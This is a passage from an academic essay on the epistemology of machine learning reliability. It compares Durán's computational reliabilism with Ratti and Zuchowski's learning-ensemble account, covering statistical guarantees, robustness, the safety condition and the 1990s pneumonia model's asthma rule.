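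They also set no thresholds, either for how often outputs must be adequate or for how similar a new context must be to the old one. No single threshold could suit every system, but developers can set one for each. McCradden and colleagues, who include London, had already applied intervention ensembles to medical AI in 2023, and they made performance thresholds one of six elements. In the main study of IDx-DR, the researchers decided beforehand that the software would have to exceed 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity. They justified this partly by citing reports that eye specialists reach only 33% to 73% sensitivity under similar conditions. A learning ensemble could easily include such a target.

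Another of the six elements is monitoring after a system enters use. Ratti and Zuchowski mention retraining and distribution shift but do not list monitoring as a component. A hospital may be well within a system's boundaries when it installs the system but outside them two years later, perhaps because it has bought new scanners.

The guidelines govern what researchers report, not how well a system performs. A model that is right 55% of the time can satisfy every item if its developers describe it fully and honestly. Good reporting helps other people find faults, but it becomes evidence of reliability only when someone reads the report and finds that the results are good. A long and complete report might even falsely reassure a hospital that has no one qualified to assess it.

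The most surprising omission from Ratti and Zuchowski's fourteen components is a confirmatory trial. In medicine, researchers first assemble an intervention ensemble and then test it in a large confirmatory study, where Kimmelman and London expect a predictable share of ensembles to fail. Ratti and Zuchowski adopt the exploratory half of drug development but largely leave out the half that tests whether patients benefit. According to McCradden and colleagues, two-fifths of the AI tools evaluated in clinical trials did not prove superior to standard care. The study of IDx-DR measured how accurately the software detected eye disease, but as of 2023 nobody had directly tested whether patients screened with it kept more of their sight.

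## Statistical guarantees and robustness as accounts of reliable machine learning

Statistical learning theory, machine learning's own mathematical theory of reliability, gives a figure for how often a model will be wrong on new cases, which neither Durán's indicators nor a learning ensemble provides. Soviet mathematicians developed its basics in the 1960s. *Reliability in Machine Learning* (Grote, Genin and Sullivan 2024) begins its survey of the debate with this theory because many later accounts respond to situations in which the theory's assumptions fail.

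### A guarantee from held-out data

The theory treats each case as a random draw from a probability distribution over pairs, such as a scan and its correct label. A model's error rate is the probability that it mislabels a newly drawn case. Developers can't observe this probability directly, but if they finish the model and then draw test cases at random, the share it gets wrong is an unbiased estimate of it.

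Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off this estimate is likely to be. With n independent test cases, the probability that the observed error rate differs from the true one by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

For 10,000 cases, ε is √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.014. So if a classifier mislabels 400 of 10,000 test scans, its true error rate lies between 2.6% and 5.4%, with 95% confidence.

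| Independent test cases | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 |

The formula holds for any model, from a rule of thumb to a network with a billion parameters, so people can estimate a model's propensity to err without knowing how it works. Alston thought every claim about reliability needs a stated range of cases, and the distribution also supplies that.

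The 95% describes the testing procedure. As Grote and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds only before anyone draws the sample. At most one in 20 such tests will be off by more than the margin, but the developers can't tell from their results whether theirs is one of them.

The guarantee also fails if the test cases influence the choice of model, as when a team reports only the best of 100 versions. Correcting for this widens the margin to 2.0 points with 10,000 cases. The correction is not enough if developers keep adjusting a model in response to its test scores. The influence can be hard to notice. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, notes that most research on deep networks relies on a few popular datasets. A developer who has read articles based on one of them may already have designed a network to suit it.

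Test cases must also be independent. Suppose the 10,000 scans come from 500 patients, and the classifier is either right on all of a patient's scans or wrong on all of them. The test then contains only 500 independent cases, and the margin is about 6 points.

The most demanding assumption is that the cases in use come from the same distribution as the test cases. Suppose 95% of the test scans came from fixed scanners, on which the classifier errs 2% of the time, and 5% came from portable ones, on which it errs 42% of the time. Its overall error rate is 4%. In a hospital where half the scans come from portable machines, it is 22%. A larger test drawn from the old mixture would not have helped, because a million cases would only have fixed the wrong figure more precisely. (A change in how common a disease is, as when a classifier moves from a specialist clinic to a screening programme, is another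 such difference.)

### Guarantees from training data

Learning theory can sometimes provide a guarantee from the training data as well. The guarantee depends on the capacity of the set of functions that developers search, which is roughly how much the best-fitting function changes when the data change slightly. Moving one data point hardly tilts a best-fitting straight line, but it can bend a fifth-degree polynomial a lot. If capacity is low and data are plentiful, error on the training data is a good guide to error on new cases.

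A crude measure of capacity is the number of functions developers can choose from. If they choose among a million, 10,000 examples are enough to estimate the chosen function's error rate to within 3 percentage points. But a network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can take 2^16,000,000 forms. By the same calculation, developers would need about 30 billion examples to estimate its error rate to within 1.4 points.

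Deep networks often do well after training on far fewer examples than the theory requires. Grote and colleagues describe reconciling this success with the theory as one of the deepest theoretical problems in machine learning. The theory is still right that a close fit to training data does not ensure good performance on new data, since a deep network trained on pure noise will fit the noise closely and then fail on new data. In practice, a statistical guarantee for a deep network therefore has to come from test data.

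Even this is difficult for foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of text or images and then adapt to many tasks. If the training data include much of the internet, developers may not know whether a test question was among them. Users also ask such varied questions that it is unclear which distribution to sample test questions from.

### What the guarantee adds to a list of indicators

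Durán's list already includes validation and benchmarking, and Durán writes that validation gives "a fair sense" of how well an algorithm will generalise to new data. The bound replaces this with a number, and its assumptions make clear when that number is worthless. A defender of computational reliabilism can count the bound as an indicator of technical performance and add that it depends on the other indicators, because Hoeffding's inequality gives no reason to think that the developers kept the test data apart or that the hospital's scans resemble the test scans.

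Grote and colleagues doubt that computational reliabilism can make full use of statistical guarantees, because deep learning lacks the theoretical foundations for them. This objection seems too strong, since a test-set guarantee requires no theory of deep learning, as they explain in their own survey. Their objection to the indicators that rely on track records and experts is better. These indicators presuppose a field with settled standards for using models, but machine learning tends to unsettle such standards. For example, people dispute how far judges should rely on algorithmic estimates of risk. When experts don't agree on how to use a model, their approval is weaker evidence that it is reliable.

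### Robustness

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, address what happens when the distribution changes. They found that researchers used the word "robustness" for many separate problems, or left it vague, and they propose a single definition. A claim of robustness has to specify four things:

- The target is whatever must stay stable, usually the model's performance in use.
- The modifier is whatever may change, usually the distribution of cases.
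- The domain is the range of changes to consider.
- The tolerance is the largest acceptable change in the target.

The target is robust if no change to the modifier within the domain alters the target by more than the tolerance. Formally, for target T, modifier M, domain D and tolerance α, d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D, where d measures the difference between two states of the target. The "do" means that somebody sets the modifier to m. Robustness therefore concerns how performance would change if a hospital replaced its scanners, even if it never does.

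Suppose a COVID-19 classifier is 90% accurate on radiographs from the machine used in training. A group of hospitals wants to use it with three other machines and will accept a loss of up to three percentage points. On these machines it is 89%, 88% and 84% accurate. By this standard it is not robust, because it loses six points on the third machine. If that machine produces only 1% of the radiographs, and the first two produce 60% and 39%, average accuracy is still 88.6%, a loss of 1.4 points. Freiesleben and Grote use this kind of contrast to distinguish robustness from uncertainty quantification, which weights each scenario by its probability. A manager estimating the total number of errors needs the average, but a doctor who uses the third machine needs to know that the classifier is 84% accurate on its radiographs. Even when accuracy is reported for each machine, a rare error with grave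 consequences can go unnoticed.

Robustness analysis of simulations compares several models of the same thing, whereas here researchers usually test one model on varied data. They have to consider several kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Natural shift: circumstances change | A model graded retinal images as well as certified ophthalmologists, but in Thai clinics it could not grade many of them because of the lighting |
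| Performative shift: the model's own predictions change the cases | Patients who distrust a triage algorithm avoid the hospital that uses it |
| Adversarial attack: someone alters the input to cause errors | A coloured patch in a scene paralyses part of a self-driving car's vision system |
| Shortcut: the model relies on an accidental feature | A pneumonia model used hooks at the edges of X-ray images |

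Developers can retrain the model, or alter the training images so that it learns to ignore differences in background or lighting. Adversarial defences tend to work only against certain attacks, and some may lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Gaps in the definition

Freiesleben and Grote hold that success on unchanged data is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Their definition does not quite support the claim that it is necessary. A program that classifies scans by tossing a coin is right half the time in every hospital, so its performance is perfectly stable, though poor. They also say that robustness is worth analysing only in a model that already performs well, which seems a better way to put it. Their formula also counts a large improvement as a failure of robustness unless d measures only losses.

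Choosing the domain is the harder problem. No model does well under every possible distribution, so Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice to the user and the context. But users may not think to include portable scanners until the classifier has failed on them. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, which Grote and colleagues discuss, Stefan Buijsman argues that a process need only be reliable in a local range of circumstances similar to the actual ones, provided the range is wide enough that a correct output is no accident. This fits Durán's idea of local reliability, though someone still has to decide which circumstances are similar.

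*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025) makes the more technical criticism that measuring robustness by accuracy lacks a theoretical justification. It proposes a measure based on Posterior Agreement, a theory of model validation. A better measure might help developers compare models, but a hospital would still want to know how many more patients the model will misdiagnose.

Computational reliabilism can easily accommodate robustness, because Durán already lists "tolerance to domain change" as part of technical performance. The definition of robustness turns this phrase into a testable claim. It also exposes an ambiguity in another of Durán's indicators, the use of data unlike the training data. Developers can use such data to test a model or to improve it, but not the same data for both. In a learning ensemble, the documented boundaries largely serve as the domain, and use-reliability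 is the disposition that robustness tests would measure, but the fourteen components include no explicit tolerance.

### Knowledge and the safety condition

Vandenburgh (2023) argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that even a reliable model may not deserve trust. Trusting a model, on this account, means treating its output as sufficient for belief without further inquiry. Vandenburgh argues that this is appropriate only if the user is in a position to know that the output is correct, and that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

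Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock, when it happens to be 8:14, has a true belief and a good reason for it, but does not know the time. In another standard example, an unidentified bus causes a crash in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses. A policy of blaming Blue Bus would be right in most such cases, but nobody knows on that basis that the company was responsible, and a court should want a witness. A model that almost never reports a rare disease is similar, since it will usually be right even if its outputs have little connection with who is ill.

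Vandenburgh explains these cases with the safety condition, which says that a person knows something only if the belief could not easily have been false. This means the belief must be true in all nearby possible situations in which the person still holds it. The belief based on the clock fails this test because the clock would still have shown 8:14 a minute later.

Suppose a model has to tell gulls from warblers. The two birds are equally common in its photographs, and 95% of the gulls are near water while 95% of the warblers are on land. A model that looks only at the background is right 95% of the time. But if someone replaced the gull in a correctly labelled picture with a warbler, the model would still label it a gull, so its correct answers are unsafe. DeGrave and colleagues ran a test of this kind on COVID-19 detectors. They paired healthy lungs with background features from COVID-19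 patients, and the detectors did worse on these images.

Reliabilists can reply that such findings matter only as signs of poor performance, so if the bird model is right 95% of the time in practice, its reliance on water is harmless. Vandenburgh answers that safety depends on hypothetical cases that may never occur, so measuring the model's real-world success rate can't replace assessing its safety. On this view, robustness is part of what makes an output knowledge, and a model that lacks it is defective even if its accuracy never falls.

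### Which possibilities are nearby

This answer works against a reliabilist who measures only track records. Durán, however, prefers propensity, which also covers cases that never arise. If the stated range includes equal numbers of birds on each background, the bird model is only 50% reliable, and a reliabilist can reject it without mentioning knowledge. The remaining dispute is whether the range should include unusual backgrounds when the model will rarely be used on them.

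Vandenburgh does not fully settle which possibilities count as nearby. In the discussion of shortcuts, swapping the bird while keeping the background counts as a nearby possibility, however unusual the combination. The discussion of distribution shift suggests a different test, that a possibility is nearby if it is probable enough where people use the model. For example, a COVID-19 detector that mistakes SARS for COVID-19 can give safe diagnoses in a hospital with almost no SARS patients, but where SARS is common, even its correct diagnoses are unsafe. The bird model is unsafe by the first test but might be safe by the second, because only 5% of the birds near water are warblers.

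The probability test is more useful to a hospital, and it brings safety close to the rate at which "COVID-19" outputs are wrong in that hospital, which a reliabilist would measure anyway. It also explains why Vandenburgh does not require models to resist every attack. Resistance matters only where attacks are likely, just as people can know that an animal is a zebra even though somebody could fool them with a painted mule.

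The distance between two images does not determine whether the situations behind them are nearby. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel of the radiograph might differ, though the situation would be nearly the same. Images can also be identical when the situations are very different, as when a hacker replaces a healthy patient's radiograph with a copy of a sick patient's.

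Computational reliabilism can count tests with altered backgrounds as technical indicators and rely on expert knowledge to decide which alterations matter. These tests would also serve as negative mechanisms in a learning ensemble, since they help to rule out shortcuts. But Vandenburgh would not let other indicators outweigh a failed test. To accommodate that, Durán would have to let failure on some indicators override the others, at least when people intend to act on an output without checking it. This standard seems too high for less demanding purposes, since a doctor, for example, does not need to know that a patient has cancer to order a second scan after an alarm.

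### A limit on stable outputs

In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) builds on Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness, compares robustness with the safety condition, and proves that some natural demands for robustness are impossible to meet.

In the simplest version, a program reads handwritten digits, and whenever it labels an image "2", it must give the same label to every image within some fixed small distance. Suppose someone changes a 2 into a 7 through a series of steps, each smaller than that distance. The program labels the first image "2", so it must label the second "2", and therefore the third, and so on to the 7. A label can meet this requirement only if the program gives it to every image or to none.

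This version assumes that all the images along the way are legitimate inputs. Hornischer's main theorem doesn't need that assumption. It relies on four general principles, one of which is that trustworthy behaviour must be robust. Together, these principles imply that no trustworthy behaviour can have a boundary with similar inputs on both sides.

Letting the required distance shrink near the boundary between 2s and 7s would avoid this problem, but almost any ordinary network would then count as robust, however badly trained, because its scores change continuously with the pixels. Hornischer finds a probabilistic requirement more promising, under which most inputs similar to a given input must receive the same label as it, and closer inputs count for more.

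The result is less of a problem for robust performance than for robust individual outputs. A digit reader can stay within one percentage point of 97% accuracy while some ambiguous images change labels, and Freiesleben and Grote's tolerance allows for that. A list of indicators should therefore include the share of outputs that stay the same under small changes, since no useful classifier can keep all of them the same.

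### Errors that statistics cannot estimate

Developers can only test a model under changes they have thought of. Scorzato argues that error analysis alone cannot overcome this limitation, and that the limitation is more severe for deep networks than for traditional scientific models.

The argument starts from the distinction between statistical and systematic uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from sources of error with a known probability distribution, such as well-understood random noise in a detector. Systematic uncertainty comes from all other sources of error, including distorted instruments, unbalanced data and models that misdescribe the phenomenon. Scientists have to make further assumptions to estimate systematic uncertainty, because infinitely many models fit any set of data but make different predictions for cases outside it.

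Suppose two networks each mislabel 4% of the same test scans as cancerous or not, but disagree on 40% of scans from a new machine. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so at least one has an error rate of 20% or more on the new machine. A hospital cannot work out which one from the original test, because both networks had the same error rate on it.

A deep network's confidence scores are a poor guide to whether its predictions are correct. Deep networks can misclassify slightly altered images with more than 99% confidence, and their scores tend to become more overconfident as inputs grow less like the training data. Bayesian methods do better in principle, since they weigh many rival models by their probability, but someone must first choose the rivals and assign each a starting probability. With a fixed model and enough data, the starting probabilities stop mattering, but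 the standard theorems that show this do not apply when a model has at least about as many parameters as data points, as deep networks often do.

Scorzato thinks traditional science copes because its models make few assumptions and apply them to many phenomena. Physicists can therefore largely agree on which rival models deserve consideration. A neural network's outputs may depend on its starting weights and on details of its training, and nobody has found simple rules for which details matter. All these details therefore have to be counted as assumptions, and there are too many for a human to review.

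For this reason, Scorzato calls interpretability a precondition for a plausible assessment of reliability. Interpretability in this sense requires only that people can grasp the assumptions that determine the result, not that they can follow each step of the computation, a requirement that would rule out most modern science. A weather simulation that performs billions of operations could be interpretable if a manageable set of equations and rules fixes its output.

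The argument is strong for cases unlike the test data. It is less convincing when Scorzato treats a success rate on test data as depending on the model's own assumptions, since Hoeffding's inequality requires no assumptions about the model. Further training does produce a new model, however, and the old test no longer strictly applies to it. Simplicity does not guarantee reliability either, since, as Scorzato acknowledges, Newton's laws passed two centuries of tests before physicists found where they fail. Scorzato also accepts that reliability matters less when people check each output independently, as they do when a model only suggests candidate drugs.

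Durán could place part of this under knowledge-based integration, because established science limits which rival models are worth considering. The sensitivity to training details suggests another technical indicator. Developers could train the same network twenty times from different starting weights and compare the results on a new hospital's scans. Wide disagreement would be a reason to distrust all twenty, but agreement would be weaker evidence that they are reliable, because networks trained on the same data may all have learned the same shortcut.

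## Where computational reliabilism and the learning-ensemble account agree and differ

Either of the two main accounts could include a statistical bound or a robustness test with little other change, which suggests that the accounts are close. In the conclusion of their 2026 paper, Ratti and Zuchowski call their account compatible with computational reliabilism but different in three respects. It covers only machine learning, it explains how each component supports reliability, and it separates reliability in the original context from reliability in a new one. Durán, who defends computational reliabilism, commented on their manuscript and thanks Ratti for pressing for clarity about BenevolentAI and its imaginary counterpart. A closer comparison partly supports the three differences and reveals several others.

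### Shared ground

Both accounts treat reliability as a disposition. Durán's "true" and Ratti and Zuchowski's "adequate" also mean nearly the same thing, since Durán requires only that outputs be true enough for the purpose. In a footnote, Ratti and Zuchowski write that they tried to stay agnostic about the classic theories of reliability, but that their account may partly overlap with Goldman's.

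The accounts also agree about opacity. Ratti and Zuchowski argue that developers can manage the risks of an opaque model without making it less opaque, much as doctors manage the risks of lithium without fully understanding how it works. They conclude that transparency is redundant as a way to reduce those risks, even if it suits machine learning. Their list of components does not support a claim this strong. They include explainable AI because it can expose shortcuts, and a check that finds faults the other components miss is not redundant.

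Both accounts require more than accuracy for reliability, and both use the face classifier as an example. Ratti and Zuchowski acknowledge that their performance dimension overlaps heavily with Durán's technical indicators, and they quote Durán on the value of validation.

Ratti and Zuchowski also link their functional dimension to Durán's knowledge-based integration, but the match is looser than they suggest. Durán is mainly concerned with the scientific knowledge that people build into an algorithm, such as the relations in BenevolentAI's graph. Ratti and Zuchowski are concerned with whether the system's purpose makes sense given what a field knows, and they add that this doesn't depend on whether the model itself contains any theory. The scan classifier does well on their version because detecting cancer from scans is a sensible medical aim, but it does poorly on a strict reading of Durán's.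 This makes their version easier to apply to machine learning.

The table sets out the main points of comparison.

| Point | Computational reliabilism | Learning ensembles | Do Ratti and Zuchowski mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency as the basis of justification | Unsuitable | Unsuitable, and redundant | Yes, as agreement |
| Technical performance | First type of indicator | Performance dimension, and much of the boundaries dimension | Yes, as overlap |
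| Scientific knowledge | Knowledge built into the algorithm or brought to its outputs | Fit between the system's purpose and established knowledge | Yes, as overlap |
| Expert knowledge | An indicator of its own | No component of its own, though experts have to supply most of the justifications | No |
| Scope | Algorithms of every kind | Machine learning | Yes, as a difference |
| How an item supports reliability | Mostly left open | Positive and negative mechanisms | Yes, as a difference |
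| New contexts | Remarks on local reliability and tolerance to domain change | A separate notion, use-reliability | Yes, as a difference |
| What is reliable | The algorithmic system | In medicine, the process of assembling ensembles; in machine learning, the system | No |
| Outside scrutiny | Third type of indicator | No dimension | No |
| Explanation tools | Part of transparency | A component that can expose faults | No |

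### Which components depend on machine learning

Ratti and Zuchowski describe computational reliabilism as covering simulations, machine learning and GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI", or symbolic systems). Durán's own chapter is less explicit about this scope. They use "AI" and "machine learning" interchangeably, and explain in a footnote that the debate they are joining concerns only machine learning. They write that the structure of a learning ensemble therefore reflects the specific features of machine learning.

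Applying the fourteen components to other algorithms suggests that this is only partly true. Most of them make sense for the small rule-based system that recommends antibiotics. Its developers should say who may use it and what software it needs. They can test it on past patients, report results separately for older and younger patients, justify their choice of metrics, and explain how they weighed missed infections against needless prescriptions. All three functional components apply unchanged. The data components need some reinterpretation because the rules came from textbooks and experts instead of training examples, but their source matters just as much. Reporting uncertainty makes sense only if the rules yield probabilities, and explainable AI adds almost nothing, since a doctor can read the rules.

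A storm simulation fits the list less well. Modellers can document the measurements that set its starting conditions, along with its hardware, users and purpose. But they face a trade-off between false positives and false negatives only if someone turns the output into a yes-or-no warning. Performance measures also need known answers, which modellers of the climate in 2100 lack. No component on the list covers whether the time steps are short enough, whether the program solves its equations correctly, or whether models with different structures agree. Those checks are much of what Durán and Formanek, writing in 2018, wanted from a simulation.

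So the components suit almost any system that classifies or predicts from data, whether or not it was produced by training. This is unsurprising, because one of the guidelines behind them, TRIPOD+AI, also covers ordinary regression. The failures that the components are meant to address are more specific to machine learning, especially shortcuts and adversarial attacks. But similar failures can occur in other systems. The antibiotic rules, for example, would be affected by something like distribution shift if resistant bacteria spread.

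The restriction to machine learning is not the same as a restriction to opaque models either. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs, counts as machine learning, but anyone can read the weights of a small model. Such a model is associationist and atheoretic but not opaque, so it has only two of the three features Ratti and Zuchowski start from. A learning ensemble could still be useful for it, since a readable model can serve the wrong purpose.

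### What is supposed to be reliable

Durán applies the word "reliable" to an algorithmic system. Ratti and Zuchowski also apply it to the process of developing a drug, and their standard for that process changed between the two versions of their paper.

In the 2025 draft, Ratti and Zuchowski called clinical translation reliable when it tends to produce a high proportion of correct outputs. These outputs were drugs with a beneficial effect and information for using the drugs elsewhere. By that standard, a company that tested twenty useless substances and correctly abandoned them all had produced no correct outputs. The 2026 standard is a high ratio of accurate information, including correct findings that a drug is useless, so the same company does very well by it. The revision fits Kimmelman and London's view of drug development better.

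The 2026 standard is easy to apply to software. Suppose a developer builds 20 classifiers, of which 5 are fit for use, and its evaluation team approves 4 of those 5 and 1 of the 15 unfit ones. The team has judged 18 of the 20 correctly, or 90%, even though three-quarters of the classifiers were unfit. Four of the five it approved are fit for use. The share of correct judgments needs the same caution as accuracy, because a team that rejected every classifier would be right 75% of the time but would never approve anything useful.

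But Ratti and Zuchowski do not apply this standard to machine learning, so ensemble-reliability there belongs to the trained system, just as reliability belongs to the algorithmic system for Durán. The accounts therefore differ less than the medical half of the paper suggests. Ratti and Zuchowski's account would differ substantially from Durán's, and probably improve on it, if they judged a learning ensemble by whether it leads people to the right verdict on a system, favourable or not.

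Ratti and Zuchowski's move from producing reliability to giving evidence of it also affected use-reliability. In the draft, they wrote that people can "safely infer" a system's reliability in a new context within the stated boundaries, but in 2026 they wrote only of reasons to believe in it. They also used a quotation from Durán and Formanek in the draft to explain reliable performance as more correct outputs than incorrect ones, but later dropped the quotation and wrote of a disposition.

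The draft had neither the positive and negative mechanisms nor a table of components. In the conclusion, Ratti and Zuchowski admitted that much more needed to be said about how the components confer reliability, and described their account simply as compatible with computational reliabilism. They then worked out the two mechanisms and, in 2026, listed them among the differences between their account and Durán's.

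One difference they don't list concerns belief in particular outputs. Durán gives a condition under which a person is justified in believing an output. Ratti and Zuchowski describe what gives people reasons to think a system is reliable, but they don't define justified belief. A doctor who accepts everything in the learning ensemble still needs some principle, such as Durán's, to get from the system's reliability to a justified belief about her patient.

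### How a component supports reliability

Ratti and Zuchowski are right to claim a difference here, because Durán declines to discuss the mechanisms by which indicators work. Their distinction between positive and negative reasons to trust a system applies fairly easily to Durán's indicators. The past success of a search method is a positive reason to trust a system that uses it. A check that new radiation software has none of the Therac-25's known faults is a negative reason. Favalli's objection to baricitinib also led to a negative reason, once doctors knew which patients should not take the drug.

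Sorting indicators this way would help decide how much weight to give each one, which Durán leaves open. Ten negative indicators rule out ten ways of failing, but the system may still be useless, whereas a single good test at an outside hospital is some evidence that it works. The distinction is otherwise coarse. Ratti and Zuchowski use "mechanism" for anything from a simple indicator to a full decision-making procedure, and they don't say how much each one should raise a person's confidence.

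### Reliability in a new context

Ratti and Zuchowski write that, to their knowledge, computational reliabilism does not reflect their distinction between ensemble-reliability and use-reliability. Durán does discuss reliability in a new context, in remarks on Watson for Oncology, and counts tolerance to domain change as a mark of technical performance. But Durán has no separate term for this kind of reliability and does not list the evidence that would support it.

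If reliability is a propensity, the two notions seem to be the same disposition over two ranges of cases. A classifier might give adequate outputs for 94% of patients at the hospital that built it and 81% at another, and we don't need two kinds of reliability to describe this. The distinction is useful mainly because the two questions are asked by different people, who have different evidence. Developers can test the system on their own patients, while a hospital that wants to buy it has the developers' documents and some knowledge of its own patients.

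Ratti and Zuchowski also have trouble separating ensemble-reliability from use-reliability. As with the functional components, their table lists performance measures and explainable AI under ensemble-reliability alone, but in the text they write that both matter for use-reliability too. The text seems right, since a shortcut that explainable AI exposes is especially likely to fail at a new hospital.

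### Outside scrutiny, documents and explanation tools

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) restates computational reliabilism and describes the social indicators as institutionalised practices, such as expert debate, public debate and stress-testing, that make reliability "contestable, auditable, and corrigible over time". It applies the view to teams of people and AI systems, and proposes a new indicator, complementarity, which is roughly the ability of such a team to do better than the people or the AI systems would alone.

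A learning ensemble has no dimension for social practices. They play a part only indirectly, because groups of researchers agreed on the reporting guidelines from which Ratti and Zuchowski took their dimensions, and good documentation makes criticism easier. But no component covers whether outsiders have looked for faults in a system, or what they found. In the cancer microbiome case, outsiders found the errors by reanalysing the data. Anyone thinking of using the models in late 2023 would have wanted to know about that reanalysis above all. Durán's third type of indicator covers such reanalysis, as well as the clinical trials that the fourteen components also omit.

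Durán puts less trust in documents. Ratti and Graves had earlier treated documentation of developers' motives and code as an indicator of reliability. Durán replies that even thorough documentation may miss the skills and non-verbal practices that go into an algorithm. This is true, but documents probably matter more to a distant buyer, who can read them and cannot observe the developers' habits.

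The accounts also treat explanation tools differently. Durán groups explainable AI with transparency, the approach that computational reliabilism is meant to replace, while Ratti and Zuchowski make it a component. Ratti and Zuchowski do not present this as a disagreement, and in the 2025 draft they cited Durán for the point that such tools may give no positive evidence that a system works. In a footnote, Durán allows that a supporter of these tools could argue that the face classifier ignored the scientifically important aspects of the pictures. If a tool showed this, Durán could count the finding as a sign of unreliability.

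### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

The two accounts explain a famous failure differently. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the mid-1990s trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced human-readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

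The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked the project's doctors about the rule at the next meeting, and the doctors worked out this explanation.

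Some invented death rates make the problem clearer.

| | With usual care | Sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 5% | 20% |
| Other patients | 11% | 13% |

Hospital records contain only outcomes under usual care, so a model trained on them learns to predict the risk of death under that care. Someone deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk if a patient is sent home. If a hospital sent 100 patients with asthma home because their predicted risk was only 5%, about 20 would die instead of 5. More test data would not expose the error, because the patients in the test set also received usual care.

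The researchers decided not to use the neural networks. They had not seen the asthma rule in the networks but were sure the networks had learned it too. According to Caruana and colleagues, they were more worried about patterns nobody had seen than about the asthma rule, which they could correct in several ways. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because they could change the pattern's weight directly.

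Their worry turned out to be reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because such patients got earlier and more aggressive care. The earlier researchers had not noticed either pattern.

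The new model was also accurate, with an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a common method whose models people cannot easily read. Ratti and Zuchowski describe the recommendation as opting for a simpler and more explainable system. That description fits the choice of logistic regression in the 1990s better than the 2015 model, which was no less accurate than the other methods in that comparison.

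In the 2015 model, each input, and some pairs of inputs, add to or subtract from a risk score, and a formula turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

An average patient's score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. If asthma subtracted 0.3 (an invented figure), an otherwise average patient would have a risk of 7.6%. Deleting the asthma term would raise this to 10%, and changing it to +0.3 would raise it to 13%. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates the deletion on a similar model and notes that the edit is conservative because the true risk may be above average.

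*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests another repair, which is to add the missing information about care and retrain the model. The new model would probably show that asthma by itself increases risk. This deals with the cause, but works only if some patients with asthma did not get intensive care. If all of them did, the data cannot separate the effect of asthma from that of the treatment.

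### Four diagnoses

Caruana thinks the problem is in the data and that whether the model is correct depends on its use. An insurance company forecasting deaths and costs should leave the asthma pattern in because it makes the forecasts more accurate, but a hospital deciding whom to admit has to take it out. Caruana therefore wants people to be able to see what a model has learned before they decide whether it suits their purpose.

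London agreed that the model could be right for one purpose and wrong for another, but did not conclude that models must be readable. He thought people should work out which decisions a dataset can support, test the model on those decisions and use it only for those.

Ratti and Zuchowski follow London. In their terms, the effect function was to sort patients by risk and the purpose function was triage. The sorting could not serve triage, which typically requires knowing a patient's risk independently of current medical practice. They argue that developers could have discovered this mismatch without a more explainable model, by documenting that the data reflected aggressive treatment.

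Durán discusses the case under the social indicators, describing a single neural network that predicted both pneumonia risk and readmission to hospital, although readmission was a separate study with different data. Durán holds that the findings were statistically accurate and that indicators of the first two types were present, but that people perceived the system as unreliable because physicians had different assumptions about what it should predict. For the point about physicians, Durán cites Theunissen and Browning (2022). Their *Putting explainable AI in context* argues more broadly that accuracy scores and heatmaps cannot make medical AI trustworthy by themselves. Doctors also need reasons to trust the people who designed it, and in medicine much of that trust comes from institutions such as certification boards and peer oversight.

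Durán's diagnosis is the least convincing of the four. "Perceived as unreliable" suggests a misunderstanding, but patients could have died whatever the physicians assumed. Durán's own definition gives a better answer, which is that the system was unreliable for triage because its outputs were inadequate for that purpose, even if an insurer could have relied on it. It is also doubtful that the second type of indicator was fully present. Doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor and could explain the rule as soon as they saw it, without needing a wider community to debate the output first. The expert knowledge they contributed belongs to the second type.

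Ratti and Zuchowski come closer to identifying the cause. Anyone who had asked what treatment the patients received could have found the mismatch before training a model, and the question applies to every patient in the data, not only to those with asthma. But the answer would have shown only that the scores were unsafe for triage, not which patients were in most danger. The team learned about asthma from a readable rule, and about lung disease and chest pain from a readable model.

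Reading a model also has limits. The doctors found the asthma rule odd because it treated asthma as lowering risk. If good treatment had only reduced a dangerous condition's contribution to the score from +0.8 to +0.3, the model would have looked sensible but still underestimated the danger of sending those patients home. Someone who knew that all the scores assumed usual care might have checked for this.

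*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* puts the reader in the position of a hospital doctor who receives such a risk estimate while deciding whom to admit. The doctor cannot infer low risk from asthma, because the patient has not yet had the intensive care that made the inference true. The doctor could catch the error by seeing that asthma had lowered the score, or by reading in the documentation that the score assumed intensive care. Ratti and Zuchowski's account could include both safeguards, since explainable AI is one of its components, although they do not use it in this case.

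### Special case, complement or rival

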